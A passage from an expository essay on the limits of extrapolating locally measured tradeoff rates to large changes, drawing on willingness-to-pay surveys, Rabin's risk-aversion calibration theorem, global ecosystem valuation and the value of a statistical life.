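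The range of improvements mattered less, and Uggeldahl and colleagues conclude that it had an effect only with the national description. Even that effect is doubtful, because the difference between 11.4 and 3.3 kroner was not statistically significant, and most of the national estimates could not be distinguished from zero. With the other two descriptions, people seem to have responded to the actual size of the improvement, as they would if their tradeoff rate were stable.

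This result depends on a model that lets the rate change. In the wide version of the local description, each of the first 21 points was worth 56.5 kroner and each further point only 15.4. The average over all 38 points is about 38 kroner, well below the 64.2 from the narrow version. Uggeldahl and colleagues note that fitting a single straight line would have produced significantly lower rates in the wide versions. The weight in a weighted sum can therefore depend on the range of amounts in the survey, even when people answer consistently.

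Among earlier studies of ranges other than price, one found an effect and another found none. Studies of the price range have more often found that higher prices change willingness to pay, although reminding people that they can reject every offer seems to reduce the effect.

### Asking which attribute is more important

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options with several attributes, sometimes skip the survey of choices and ask people how important each attribute is. The usual model rescales every attribute so that the worst option on the list scores 0 and the best scores 1, then multiplies each score by a weight. If the weights are k₁ and k₂ and the ranges are R₁ and R₂, the tradeoff rate is:

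rate = (k₁/R₁) / (k₂/R₂)

Suppose someone is comparing jobs that differ by up to 10 days of holiday and up to $10,000 in salary, and gives the two equal weight. One day of holiday is then worth $1,000. If a new offer widens the salary range to $20,000, the weight on salary has to double relative to the weight on holiday to keep the rate at $1,000 a day. But if the person still says the two are equally important, the rate becomes $2,000 a day.

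Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their weights too little when the range of options changed. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that weights responded better to the range when people had to trade specific amounts against each other than when they rated importance directly. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney considers it a critical and very common mistake to ask about importance without stating a range. For example, saying that clean air is more important than money doesn't specify how much money someone would give up for how much cleaner air.

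One remedy is swing weighting, in which analysts ask people how much they value moving each attribute from its worst level to its best. This ties each weight to a definite change, and anyone who applies the weight to a wider range has to assume that the rate stays the same there.

### Arbitrary starting points

Even an irrelevant number can affect what people offer to pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students at MIT to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would buy each of several products at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something. Students with digits in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16.

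The students' relative values were much more sensible. Almost all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. In another experiment, people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. An arbitrary first price influenced how much they asked for overall, but they consistently asked for more when the noise lasted longer. The real and hypothetical donors in Chung's rainforest survey showed the same pattern.

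A rate between two goods is a ratio, so an anchor that triples a person's money value for both clean rivers and quiet streets does not change the rate between them. But the anchor distorts fitted weights when the analyst compares either good with money, or with a good that people valued after seeing a different anchor.

Anchoring is also less reliable than the keyboard figures suggest. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) used a similar procedure and found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. The factor of 3.5 between the highest and lowest fifths in the MIT experiment is therefore near the top of the range an analyst should expect from an irrelevant number.

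### Choosing and matching

A person can express a tradeoff rate by choosing between two options or by filling in a number that makes them equally good. In economic theory, both methods give the same rate. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, used a question about road safety in Israel to compare the two methods. One programme would reduce annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million.

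When people chose between the two programmes, 67 percent picked the one that saved more lives. It cost $43 million more and prevented 70 more deaths, so they in effect valued preventing a death at more than about $614,000. Other people saw the same problem with one of the numbers missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4 percent of them gave an answer that implied a preference for the more expensive programme, so almost all of them valued preventing a death at less than $614,000.

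Tversky and colleagues argued that people who have to choose look for a good reason, and tend to pick the option that is better on the most important attribute. Matching makes them think about amounts. No single weight on safety can describe both sets of answers. It isn't obvious which set an agency should prefer, because the choosers may have neglected the cost and the matchers may have treated a serious question as mere arithmetic.

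### Whether people construct or discover their preferences

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded from results like these that people often have no tradeoff rate in mind before someone asks for one. They construct a preference as they answer, and the question affects the result. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's best-known evidence, published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Jerry Hausman, quoted by the OECD, made a harsher version of the claim about environmental surveys, saying that respondents "invent their answers on the fly".

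The economist Charles Plott argued instead that people discover their preferences. In his view, their first answers in an unfamiliar task contain mistakes, but with practice, clear instructions and real incentives they settle on stable preferences. His own experiments gave this idea mixed support. In 1979, Plott and David Grether set out to show that the reversals between bets came from poor experimental methods, but the reversals persisted when people played for real money. In 2005, Plott and Kathryn Zeiler took great care to ensure that participants understood the pricing procedure, and found no significant gap between WTA and WTP for mugs. According to Vossler and colleagues, later experiments with similar procedures did not reproduce this result for other goods and groups of people.

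The best support for Plott's view on public goods comes from Vossler and colleagues. They reviewed 45 earlier surveys that compared WTA and WTP, and found that 91 percent relied entirely on formats other than a single yes-or-no question. Many let people name their own price, which gives respondents a reason to exaggerate. In 73 percent, payment was always voluntary or avoidable. The researchers then ran their own survey on protecting wetlands in northern Quebec. They used separate samples for the two measures and a single vote on a compulsory payment. Among people who thought the survey had at least a moderate chance of influencing the government, the ratio of WTA to WTP was between 1.0 and 1.2.

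Among people who thought the survey was unlikely to matter, the estimates of WTA were implausibly large and very imprecise. This fits the idea that people answer more carefully when something depends on it. But the researchers asked about these beliefs rather than assigning them at random, so people who thought the survey would matter may also have differed in other ways. A ratio of WTA to WTP near 1 also doesn't prove that the answers are accurate, because Hanemann's theory predicts a larger gap for wetlands that nothing else can replace.

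The wider evidence on incentives and practice is inconsistent. Horowitz and McConnell found that gaps were not significantly smaller in experiments with real money than in hypothetical ones, and were larger with methods that gave people an incentive to be truthful. Tuncel and Hammitt, who covered more studies, found smaller gaps with such methods and when people had experience of valuing the good. Practice clearly narrowed the gap in one series of auctions for mugs and contaminated sandwiches, with about 60 participants, but had no effect in some other experiments. Horowitz and McConnell add that practice has limited relevance for environmental policy, where people rarely face the same decision twice.

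*On the relation between willingness to accept and willingness to pay* (2021) used real incentives to measure both values for a lottery in samples totalling 4,000 American adults. People's WTA and WTP were each fairly stable over time, but the two were essentially uncorrelated. In a later version, Chapman, Dean and colleagues describe them as "at best, weakly correlated". The stability counts against the view that people make up their answers each time. The low correlation counts against the view that both measures reveal the same underlying value, because people with a high WTP should then tend to have a high WTA as well.

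Plott's view fits familiar goods that people can practise trading better, while Lichtenstein and Slovic's fits unfamiliar public goods better. The keyboard and lottery experiments show that constructed answers can still be orderly and repeatable, which makes them easy to mistake for values that would stay the same if the question changed. If preferences are constructed, there may be no fact about what people would want at extreme allocations, but that is a separate, philosophical question.

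### The size of the error in a fitted weight

The table gives each shift as a ratio of the higher value to the lower. The figure for a single straight line is calculated from the rates Uggeldahl and colleagues reported.

| Change in the question or analysis | Ratio |
|---|---|
| WTA instead of WTP, all goods (Tuncel and Hammitt) | 3.3 |
| WTA instead of WTP, environmental goods (Tuncel and Hammitt) | 6.2 |
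| WTA instead of WTP, Quebec wetlands, people who thought the survey mattered (Vossler and colleagues) | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Top price of $10,000 instead of $200, mean WTP (Parsons and Myers) | 22 |
| Same change in top price, median WTP (Parsons and Myers) | 1 |
| Local instead of national description, narrow range (Uggeldahl and colleagues) | 5.6 |
| Narrow instead of wide range, local description, rate allowed to change (Uggeldahl and colleagues) | 1.1 |
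| Same change in range, single straight line | 1.7 |
| Highest instead of lowest fifth of anchors, keyboard (Ariely and colleagues) | 3.5 |

These ratios can't just be multiplied together, because several of the effects may have the same cause and a careful survey designer can avoid some of them. A rough working assumption is that two reasonable surveys of the same unfamiliar public good could produce weights that differ by a factor of three. An analyst who doesn't know whether a particular survey came out high or low should allow for that factor in both directions. Moore and colleagues' estimate of $10.70 for a point of biodiversity would then become a range from about $3.60 to $32. By comparison, their choice of statistical model changed the estimate by no more than about a fifth.

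A larger sample would not narrow this range, because everyone in a survey sees the same kind of question. The error matters more when the decision is close. A programme that appears to be worth ten times its cost is still worth having if the weight is three times too high, but one that appears to be worth twice its cost may not be.

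## What answers near the status quo leave open about distant allocations

Even if people report their tradeoff rate exactly, their answers give only the slope of their indifference curve at the status quo, and perhaps its shape nearby. Many curves have the same slope there, and they can be far apart at an extreme allocation.

### Two ways to value 100 units

Imagine a planner with 100 units to divide between two goods, x and y. The status quo is 50 units of each, written (50, 50), and people there say that one unit of x is worth 1.1 units of y. Two value functions fit this answer equally well:

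- 1.1x + y
- 1.1√x + √y

The first is a weighted sum, so its rate is 1.1 everywhere. In the second, each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. Its rate is 1.1√(y/x), which is also 1.1 when x and y are equal.

A researcher could try to tell the two functions apart by asking about allocations on either side of the status quo. The second function's rate is about 1.22 at (45, 55) and just under 1.00 at (55, 45), so over this range it never differs from the weighted sum's rate by much more than 10 percent. Changes in wording have shifted survey answers by far more. Using identical wording at both allocations would help, because an error that multiplies both rates by the same factor cancels out when the researcher compares them.

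Loss aversion is harder to rule out. Someone whose underlying values are the weighted sum might count a loss 10 percent more heavily than an equal gain. Starting from (50, 50), this person would give up at most 1.0 unit of y to gain a unit of x, and would want at least 1.21 units of y to part with a unit of x. These are almost exactly the rates that the square-root function produces at (55, 45) and (45, 55).

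The two functions rank (100, 0) and the status quo in opposite orders. The weighted sum rises from 105 at the status quo to 110 at (100, 0), so an optimizer that maximized it would move there. The square-root function falls from 14.85 to 11.0. The two scales are not comparable, but for each function we can find the equal split with the same value as (100, 0). Under the weighted sum, it is 52.4 units of each good, slightly better than the status quo. Under the square-root function, it is 27.4 units of each, so moving to (100, 0) is as bad as losing 45 percent of both goods.

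### The slope and the remainder

Calculus separates what the survey measured from what it did not. Let s be the status quo and q another allocation, with Δx more of one good and Δy more of the other. If value V is smooth, then:

V(q) = V(s) + VₓΔx + VᵧΔy + R

Here Vₓ and Vᵧ are the gains from a little more x and a little more y at the status quo. The tradeoff rate is Vₓ/Vᵧ, so accurate answers fix the two middle terms, apart from the choice of scale. The remainder R depends on how the slopes change between s and q. Near the status quo it is approximately:

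R ≈ ½(VₓₓΔx² + 2VₓᵧΔxΔy + VᵧᵧΔy²)

The second derivatives Vₓₓ and Vᵧᵧ describe how quickly the value of an extra unit of a good changes as people get more of that good. The mixed term Vₓᵧ describes how having more of one good changes the value of an extra unit of the other. A move ten times larger multiplies the first-order terms by 10 and the second-order remainder R by 100. Knowing the tradeoff rate at the status quo does not help determine R.

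For the square-root function, the straight-line prediction and the true change in value compare as follows:

| Allocation | Predicted change | True change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (55, 45) | +0.035 | +0.017 | 0.019 |
| (60, 40) | +0.071 | −0.004 | 0.075 |
| (75, 25) | +0.177 | −0.323 | 0.500 |
| (100, 0) | +0.354 | −3.849 | 4.203 |

Doubling the move from 5 units to 10 multiplies the error by four, as the formula implies. Increasing it from 5 units to 50 multiplies the error by about 226 instead of 100, because √y becomes very steep as y approaches zero. Even knowing the exact curvature at the status quo would not remove the error, since including the second-order terms lowers the predicted value at (100, 0) from 15.2 to about 13.3, still well above the true 11.0.

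### A limit on the error when each unit adds less

The straight line was too optimistic at every allocation in the table. This always happens when value is concave, which means that a blend of two allocations is worth at least as much as the same blend of their values. In symbols:

V(q) ≤ V(s) + VₓΔx + VᵧΔy

To see why, go a fraction t of the way from s to q. Concavity guarantees that value at this point is at least (1 − t)V(s) + tV(q). Rearranging gives:

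V(q) − V(s) ≤ [V(s + t(q − s)) − V(s)] / t

As t shrinks towards zero, the right-hand side approaches the slope at the status quo times the full distance, which is the straight-line prediction. Davenport and Romberg (2026) give the mirror-image result for convex functions, which lie on or above their tangent lines.

If value is concave and the straight-line estimate from local weights puts a distant allocation below the status quo, the allocation is worse. If the estimate puts it above the status quo, the allocation could be better or worse. Local weights can therefore rule out a distant allocation but can't justify choosing one. They also can't reliably rank two distant allocations, because the estimate may overstate the value of one by much more than the other.

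If an estimate overstates the value of having very little of a good, it understates the harm of falling to that level. The estimate of about $700 a year for a collapse in biodiversity from 70 to 5 extrapolated the local rate in a straight line. With the logarithm that Moore and colleagues assumed, the same rate gives $10.70 × 70 × ln(70/5), or about $1,980 a year.

### Thresholds and goods that need each other

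Some goods violate the assumption of concavity. If a lake is far too dirty for swimming, the first few points of improvement may be worth little, while the point that makes it safe is worth a lot. A line based on the answers of people at that lake would understate the value of a full clean-up. People at a comfortably safe lake might put a low value on one more point, and a line based on their answers would understate the harm of losing ten. The local answers don't show where the threshold is in either case.

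Goods that are valuable only together cause a different problem. For a person with U = xy, linear extrapolation from (10, 10) gives a value of 300 at (20, 20), but the true value is 400. This error depends on the scale and disappears if we use √(xy), which ranks all allocations in the same order. On either scale, though, linear extrapolation still fails to capture the harm of having only one of the two goods.

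All four functions below have a rate of exactly 1.1 at (50, 50):

| Value function | Rate at (45, 55) | Rate at (55, 45) | Equal split as good as (100, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x² + y² | 0.90 | 1.34 | 72.4 of each |
| 1.1x + y | 1.10 | 1.10 | 52.4 of each |
| 1.1√x + √y | 1.22 | 0.99 | 27.4 of each |
| x^1.1 × y | 1.34 | 0.90 | none of either |

The first row could suit a conservation planner who thinks one large reserve protects more species than two half-sized ones. The last row suits goods such as food and water, where having none of one makes the other useless. Good answers at (45, 55) and (55, 45) could distinguish these two rows, but distinguishing neighbouring rows would require more precision than most surveys achieve.

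Economists have estimated the size of this kind of error for whole economies. They can use Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem to estimate how a small change in one industry's productivity affects national output, weighting the change by the industry's share of sales. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, added the terms that this linear rule leaves out, which almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Oil accounts for a modest share of sales in normal times, but many industries cannot run without it. In an earlier version, Baqaee and Farhi (2017) found that the extra terms amplify the effects of bad shocks and reduce those of good ones, as a concave function would.

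### Why the margin of error doesn't help

An analyst might hope that the usual statistical margin of error would give warning of all this. It does widen with distance. If an analyst fits a straight line to n observations with random error σ, the standard error of the line's height at a point x₀ is:

σ √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

The second term under the root is zero at x̄, the average of the observations, and grows with the square of the distance from x̄. Far from the data, the standard error therefore grows roughly in proportion to that distance.

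Suppose 1,000 people each rate one division of the 100 units, with x spread evenly between 45 and 55. Their true values follow the square-root function, and each rating includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the fitted line is about 0.003 at the centre, 0.006 at x = 55 and 0.055 at x = 100. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average rating at x = 100 runs from about 15.1 to 15.3, but the true value is 11.0.

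The interval is so badly wrong because the formula assumes the relationship is a straight line. It accounts for uncertainty about which line fits best, but not for the possibility that the relationship isn't linear. A standard test for curvature would miss the bend in these data more often than not, since the bend lowers the ratings at the ends of the range by less than 0.02.

With 10,000 ratings, the test would usually detect the bend, and the analyst would probably switch to a quadratic curve. The prediction at x = 100 would then be about 13.3, with a 95 percent interval from 12.7 to 14.0. The additional data would improve the estimate, but the interval would still exclude the true value.

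Another approach is to report the range of curves that the data allow. *Bounding risk aversion (2026)* does this for attitudes to risk. Most studies assume a particular form for the utility function, such as one with risk aversion that stays constant as income changes. Without such an assumption, a person's choices may only set upper and lower bounds on their risk aversion. The paper develops a procedure for finding the tightest bounds that fit the data.

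### Rabin's calibration theorem

Risk also provides a case where a small judgment provably has absurd consequences for distant allocations. We can treat money if a coin lands heads and money if it lands tails as two goods, so a bet on the coin trades one for the other. Someone who refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 is stating a local tradeoff rate, because they won't give up $100 in one outcome for $110 in the other.

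Economists usually model choices between risky options with expected utility. A person assigns a utility to each possible level of total wealth, weights each utility by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. If utility is concave, the person is risk-averse, because a dollar lost matters more than a dollar gained. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Rabin (2000) proved that if such a person refuses an even bet to lose $100 or win $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or win any amount, however large.

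The proof applies the same refusal at one wealth level after another. Let one unit of utility be what the person would lose by becoming $100 poorer.

1. They refuse the bet now, so a gain of $110 adds at most 1 unit.
2. They would also refuse it after gaining $110. The next $110 therefore adds no more than the last $100 did, which by concavity is at most 10/11 of what the first $110 added.
3. The same step applies at every higher level of wealth. Total gains can never exceed 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + ..., which adds up to 11 units.
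4. Losses grow in the opposite direction. The second $100 costs at least as much as the first. After that, each further $100 costs at least as much as the previous $100 plus a tenth of the $100 before it, because refusing the bet means that losing another $100 is at least as bad as gaining $110 back would be good.
5. The first ten losses of $100 therefore cost at least 1, 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.31 and so on, which comes to about 14.2 units.

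Losing $1,000 lowers the person's utility by at least 14.2 units and no prize raises it by more than 11, so the person refuses the bet even if they could win a billion dollars.

Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a simpler proof with a looser limit of $1,680. It shows that the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least one eleventh for every $210 of additional wealth. Someone who became $21,000 richer would value an extra dollar less than one ten-thousandth as much as before. Nobody thinks this describes real people, yet refusing the original bet seems ordinary.

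The problem also arises if people choose partly at random, as most survey models assume. *Risk Aversion Reversals (2026)* shows that under this assumption, small-stakes choices can lead to counterintuitive predictions about larger stakes.

### Whether people refuse at every level of wealth

A single refusal proves very little because the key assumption, as Gelman (2005) pointed out, is that the refusal holds across a wide range of wealth. An extrapolator makes a similar assumption when applying the tradeoff rate from one allocation to all the others.

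Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, argue that the assumption is unrealistic because it implies more risk aversion than studies of real behaviour have found. Expected utility causes no paradox at the levels of risk aversion they consider realistic. For example, a person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth refuses the $100/$110 bet only if they have less than $1,100, because (W + 110)(W − 100) is greater than W² once their wealth W passes that amount. Even someone ten times as risk-averse, on the scale economists normally use, would accept the bet with wealth above about $11,000.

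Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, reply that the refusal doesn't need to hold at every level of wealth. If a person refuses the small bet at every wealth level within a $20,000 range, then at the bottom of that range they must also refuse an even bet to lose $3,450 or gain $10 million, and refuse to pay four cents for a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning $10 million. This weakens the premise but doesn't show that anyone satisfies it. The person with logarithmic utility doesn't, because they stop refusing the small bet once their wealth reaches $1,100.

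Harrison, Lau and colleagues tested the premise in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (2017). They gave 590 students 28 choices, each between a certain sum and a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff. The certain sum ranged from $15 to $135, and many of the gains and losses relative to it were the same at low and high sums. The estimated chance of choosing the certain sum fell from 68 percent at $15 to 33 percent at $135, so students often accepted gambles at the higher sums that they would have refused at the lower ones.

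This is good evidence against assuming that a refusal at one level carries over to another. Expected utility over total wealth may not explain the change, because an extra $120 should barely affect someone who judges a gamble by everything they own. The students may instead have compared the possible loss with the sum in front of them.

### Utility over changes in wealth

Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler concluded that expected utility theory was implausible, and proposed that loss aversion explains much of why people refuse small bets. Cox and Sadiraj object that the theorem affects only one version of expected utility. The theory's axioms don't specify whether utility depends on total wealth or on income, meaning the amount a person wins or loses.

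In one example, each dollar lost reduces a person's utility by approximately 0.9, and a gain of y dollars adds y^0.9. At every level of wealth, this person refuses an even bet that could lose them $100 unless they could win about $149. But they would accept an even bet to lose $1,680 or gain $3,412. The refusal does not compound, because the utility function starts from zero for each new bet, regardless of earlier gains or losses.

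This avoids the absurd result, but the function ranks gains and losses relative to the person's current wealth, so it can't by itself rank final levels of wealth. Cox and Sadiraj partly address this with a second model, in which utility depends separately on initial wealth and income. They also show that a different pattern of refusals of small gambles, involving only gains, would produce absurd predictions for a wide range of theories, including a leading one based on loss aversion.

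Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give another reason to think that people don't consider their total wealth when they refuse a small bet. Most people already face much larger risks, for example from investments. If the existing risk is large enough, adding a small favourable bet makes them at least as likely to reach or exceed any given level of wealth. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then accept the bet, however risk-averse they are.

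Under one common distribution, an existing risk with a standard deviation of about $10,000 is enough to make an even bet to lose $500 or gain $550 worth taking for anyone who prefers more money to less. A $100,000 investment in a stock index fund has a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. Yet in an earlier survey of bank clients with median wealth above $10 million, 71 percent turned down a hypothetical bet of this kind. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who refuse such bets either violate the preference for more money or judge the bet separately from their other risks, which is called narrow framing. If narrow framing is the explanation, their refusals reveal little about how they value different levels of total wealth.

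The extreme predictions also depend on knowing the odds a person assigns to each outcome. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, lets people use their own probabilities, even for a coin toss. Someone who refuses to risk $100 for a gain of $110 must then refuse to risk $1,000 for $1,100, but may risk $1,000 for $1,200. In general, refusing one bet implies refusing another only if the other has at least as large a loss and no higher a ratio of gain to loss.

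## Policy cases in which local rates were applied to large changes

Economists and officials have applied local rates to changes far larger than any people had judged. They did this to value the world's ecosystems, to decide how much to spend on reducing large risks of death, and to choose which medical treatments Oregon would pay for. Critics attacked the results in all three cases, but some of the faults they found came from poor data rather than extrapolation.

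### A price for the world's ecosystems

Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues (1997), in *The Value of the World's Ecosystem Services and Natural Capital*, valued 17 services that nature provides, such as flood control, pollination and food. They collected more than 100 studies, many of which relied on people's willingness to pay, and converted the results into dollars per hectare per year. They then multiplied the average for each type of environment by its total area.

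| Environment | Area (million hectares) | Value per hectare per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | 33,200 | $252 | $8.4 trillion |
| Estuaries | 180 | $22,832 | $4.1 trillion |
| Tropical forest | 1,900 | $2,007 | $3.8 trillion |
| Swamps and floodplains | 165 | $19,580 | $3.2 trillion |
| Coral reefs | 62 | $6,075 | $0.4 trillion |

The estimated value of all the environments together was $33 trillion a year, within a range of $16 trillion to $54 trillion. About half of the $33 trillion came from a single service, nutrient cycling. The paper compared the total with a world gross national product (GNP) of $18 trillion, which was the figure for 1987. *The value of ecosystem services* (Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues, 1998), a reply to critics, corrected GNP to about $25 trillion, which lowers the ratio of the total to GNP from 1.8 to 1.3.

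The main objection was to multiplying per-hectare values by total area. A study of one wetland estimates what a hectare is worth while all the other wetlands are still there, which is a poor guide to what people would lose if every wetland disappeared. The economist Michael Toman, in a reply whose title began *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services* (1998), called the total "a serious underestimate of infinity". A participant in a 1998 workshop of ecologists and economists similarly argued in Times Higher Education that the earth's total value is infinite or undefined because people can't live without it, and that economists should instead value the predicted effects of particular policies.

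Bockstael and colleagues (2000), in *On Measuring Economic Values for Nature*, objected that economic value is defined only for a stated change, as the amount people would pay for it or accept as compensation. The $33 trillion estimate fits neither definition if the change is the loss of all ecosystems. People can't pay more than they have, but the estimate is 1.3 times world income, so a household earning $50,000 a year would have to pay about $66,000. The amount people would accept has no such limit, but no sum would compensate them for a world in which they could not survive.

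Costanza and colleagues had anticipated much of this. In their 1997 paper, they described the total value of ecosystems as infinite "in one sense" and presented their figures as marginal values, which apply to small changes from current conditions. They also listed 12 limitations, including the assumption that there are no sharp thresholds or irreversible changes. In their reply, they compared the calculation to national accounting, which also multiplies prices by quantities. They argued that agriculture has infinite value in the same sense as ecosystems, because there would be no economy without it, but nobody objects when statisticians multiply the price of wheat by the size of the harvest. They added that valuing a large change from current conditions requires a model in which all the values change as the system adapts.

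They also answered the economist Robert Ayres, who had argued that ecosystem services can't be worth more than GNP. They compared two identical planets, one of which charges for ecosystem services at their marginal value while the other provides them free. The second planet's GNP leaves out the free services, so their value can exceed it. This answers Ayres well, but it doesn't meet the objection from Bockstael and colleagues, because the first planet's larger GNP would still not measure what its residents would pay to keep all their ecosystems.

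Comparing the total with national accounts is reasonable as long as nobody treats it as the value of a large change. Costanza and colleagues came close to doing so in 1997 when they argued that replacing ecosystem services would require increasing GNP by at least $33 trillion. They called this figure a minimum partly because the services become more valuable as they become scarcer. If value is concave, extrapolating in a straight line does understate such a loss. But this applies only to the extrapolation error, and the values per hectare could themselves be much too high or too low.

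Costanza, de Groot and colleagues (2014) repeated the calculation in *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services* with data from more than 300 locations, and the results show how uncertain the earlier values were. New values per hectare roughly tripled the total, from $46 trillion to $145 trillion in 2007 dollars, with the same ecosystem areas and method of extrapolation. With the areas of 2011, the total was $125 trillion. Estimates for coral reefs ranged from $36,794 to $2,129,122 per hectare, and even the lowest was about four times the 1997 average, adjusted for inflation.

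Costanza and colleagues say the 1997 paper was meant to raise awareness, with no particular decision in mind. Better data could settle whether the marginal total is closer to $46 trillion or $145 trillion, but neither figure would measure the value of losing every hectare, however good the data on single hectares.

### A rate that rises with scarcity

An analyst can also keep the local rate and let it change as ecosystems shrink and incomes grow. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, estimate how fast it should change. They assume that well-being depends on market goods C and ecosystem services E in the following way:

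U = [αCᵖ + (1 − α)Eᵖ]^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

The number α sets the importance of market goods, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one good can replace the other. The tradeoff rate, in market goods per unit of ecosystem services, is:

rate = [(1 − α)/α] × (C/E)^(1/σ)

If σ is infinite, the function is a weighted sum and the tradeoff rate never changes. Otherwise, if market goods C grow at a rate g_C and ecosystem services E at a rate g_E, the tradeoff rate grows by (g_C − g_E)/σ a year, so it rises whenever market goods grow faster than ecosystem services. Drupp and colleagues call this growth the relative price change.

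It is hard to observe σ directly, but with this function 1/σ equals the income elasticity of WTP, the percentage rise in WTP for a one percent rise in income. (Scope elasticity describes how WTP responds to the amount of the good.) Drupp and colleagues collected 735 pairs of average income and average WTP from 396 contingent-valuation studies in 74 countries. They estimated an income elasticity of 0.59, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.72.

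The growth rates come from data for 1993 to 2016. World output per person grew by 1.82 percent a year. Ecosystem services declined by 1.01 percent a year, a simple average of trends in forest area, wildlife populations, extinction risk, air quality and climate. Multiplying the gap of 2.83 percentage points by 0.59 gives a relative price change of about 1.7 percent a year.

When the World Bank values the non-timber benefits of forests, it assumes that a hectare provides the same value every year for a century. Drupp and colleagues calculate a relative price change of 1.27 percent a year for forests, which makes the value per hectare 47 percent higher after 30 years. Including this change raises the present value of these benefits by 40 percent at the Bank's discount rate of 4 percent. For ecosystem services as a whole, the increase is 58 percent at a discount rate of 4 percent and 97 percent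 at 2 percent. The conclusion of Drupp and colleagues' article gives a lower range of 43 to 71 percent, but the article's formula reproduces the higher figures.

The adjustment improves on a fixed price, but it depends on another extrapolation. The studies compare people with different incomes, so they provide evidence about the effect of a rise in C. The effect of a fall in E is inferred from the assumed function, in which only the ratio of C to E matters. Direct evidence on that effect is mixed. Drupp and colleagues cite one review that found lower WTP where there was more forest, as the function predicts, and another that found the opposite.

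The elasticity may not be constant either. It was 0.67 in the lowest-income quarter of the sample and 1.91 in the highest-income quarter, though the second estimate is imprecise. Where a study valued several sizes of improvement, Drupp and colleagues used the smallest, because it was closest to what respondents knew. This is sensible for estimating a local rate, but it leaves out some of the evidence on larger changes. They also acknowledge assuming that preferences about small projects scale up to the whole world.

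If we use the original total of $33 trillion and the corrected GNP of $25 trillion for C, ecosystem services are worth 1.32 times as much as market goods at the margin. The function then implies that people would accept the loss of every ecosystem in exchange for about 7.8 times as many market goods (2.32^(1/0.41)). A weighted sum would imply 2.32 times as many. The higher figure is less absurd, but nobody would survive the loss. With an elasticity below 1, the rate rises without limit as ecosystems disappear, but the total loss stays finite.

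Drupp and colleagues discuss a version with a critical minimum level of ecosystem services, Ē, below which people could not meet their needs. The relative price change becomes:

0.59 × [g_C − g_E × E/(E − Ē)]

With the same growth rates, the adjustment is about 2.3 percent a year when ecosystem services are at twice the minimum, and 7.6 percent when they are only 10 percent above it. The correct adjustment therefore depends on how close ecosystem services are to the minimum, which surveys about small improvements can't reveal.

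### The value of a statistical life

Workers in dangerous jobs tend to earn more than workers in similar but safer jobs. Suppose workers accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year for an extra $1,000. For every 10,000 such workers, employers pay an additional $10 million and one more worker dies on average. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of roughly this size to decide whether safety regulations are worth their cost.

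Despite the name, it is a tradeoff rate between money and small risks. Scaling it up in a straight line means multiplying the risk by $10 million:

- 1 in 10,000 × $10 million = $1,000
- 1 in 10 × $10 million = $1 million

Most people can afford the first sum but could never raise the second, however much they wanted to avoid the risk. The decision analyst Ronald Howard therefore used a "small-risk value of life" and held that above some probability of death, no payment would be enough to persuade someone to accept the risk.

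Expected utility shows where the straight line fails. Let w be everything a person can spend over the rest of their life and u(w) the utility of living with that amount, and suppose money has no value to them after death. Their WTP to remove a risk p and their WTA to take it on satisfy:

- u(w − WTP) = (1 − p)u(w)
- (1 − p)u(w + WTA) = u(w)

When p is small, both amounts are close to p × u(w)/u′(w), where u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar. The ratio u(w)/u′(w) is the value of a statistical life. Suppose a person has $2 million and a utility of ln(w/13,500), so that living on less than $13,500 in total would be worse than death. Their value of a statistical life is then about $10 million.

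| Risk of death | Straight line | WTP to remove it | WTA to take it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $98,000 | $104,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $790,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $1.8 million | $295 million |

The straight-line extrapolation is still accurate at a risk of 1 in 100, which is 100 times the risk used to derive the rate. At 1 in 2 it is useless, because it overstates what the person could pay to avoid the risk and greatly understates what they would demand to accept it. The table also assumes that the person can spend future earnings today. Someone limited to one year's income reaches the most they can pay at a much lower risk.

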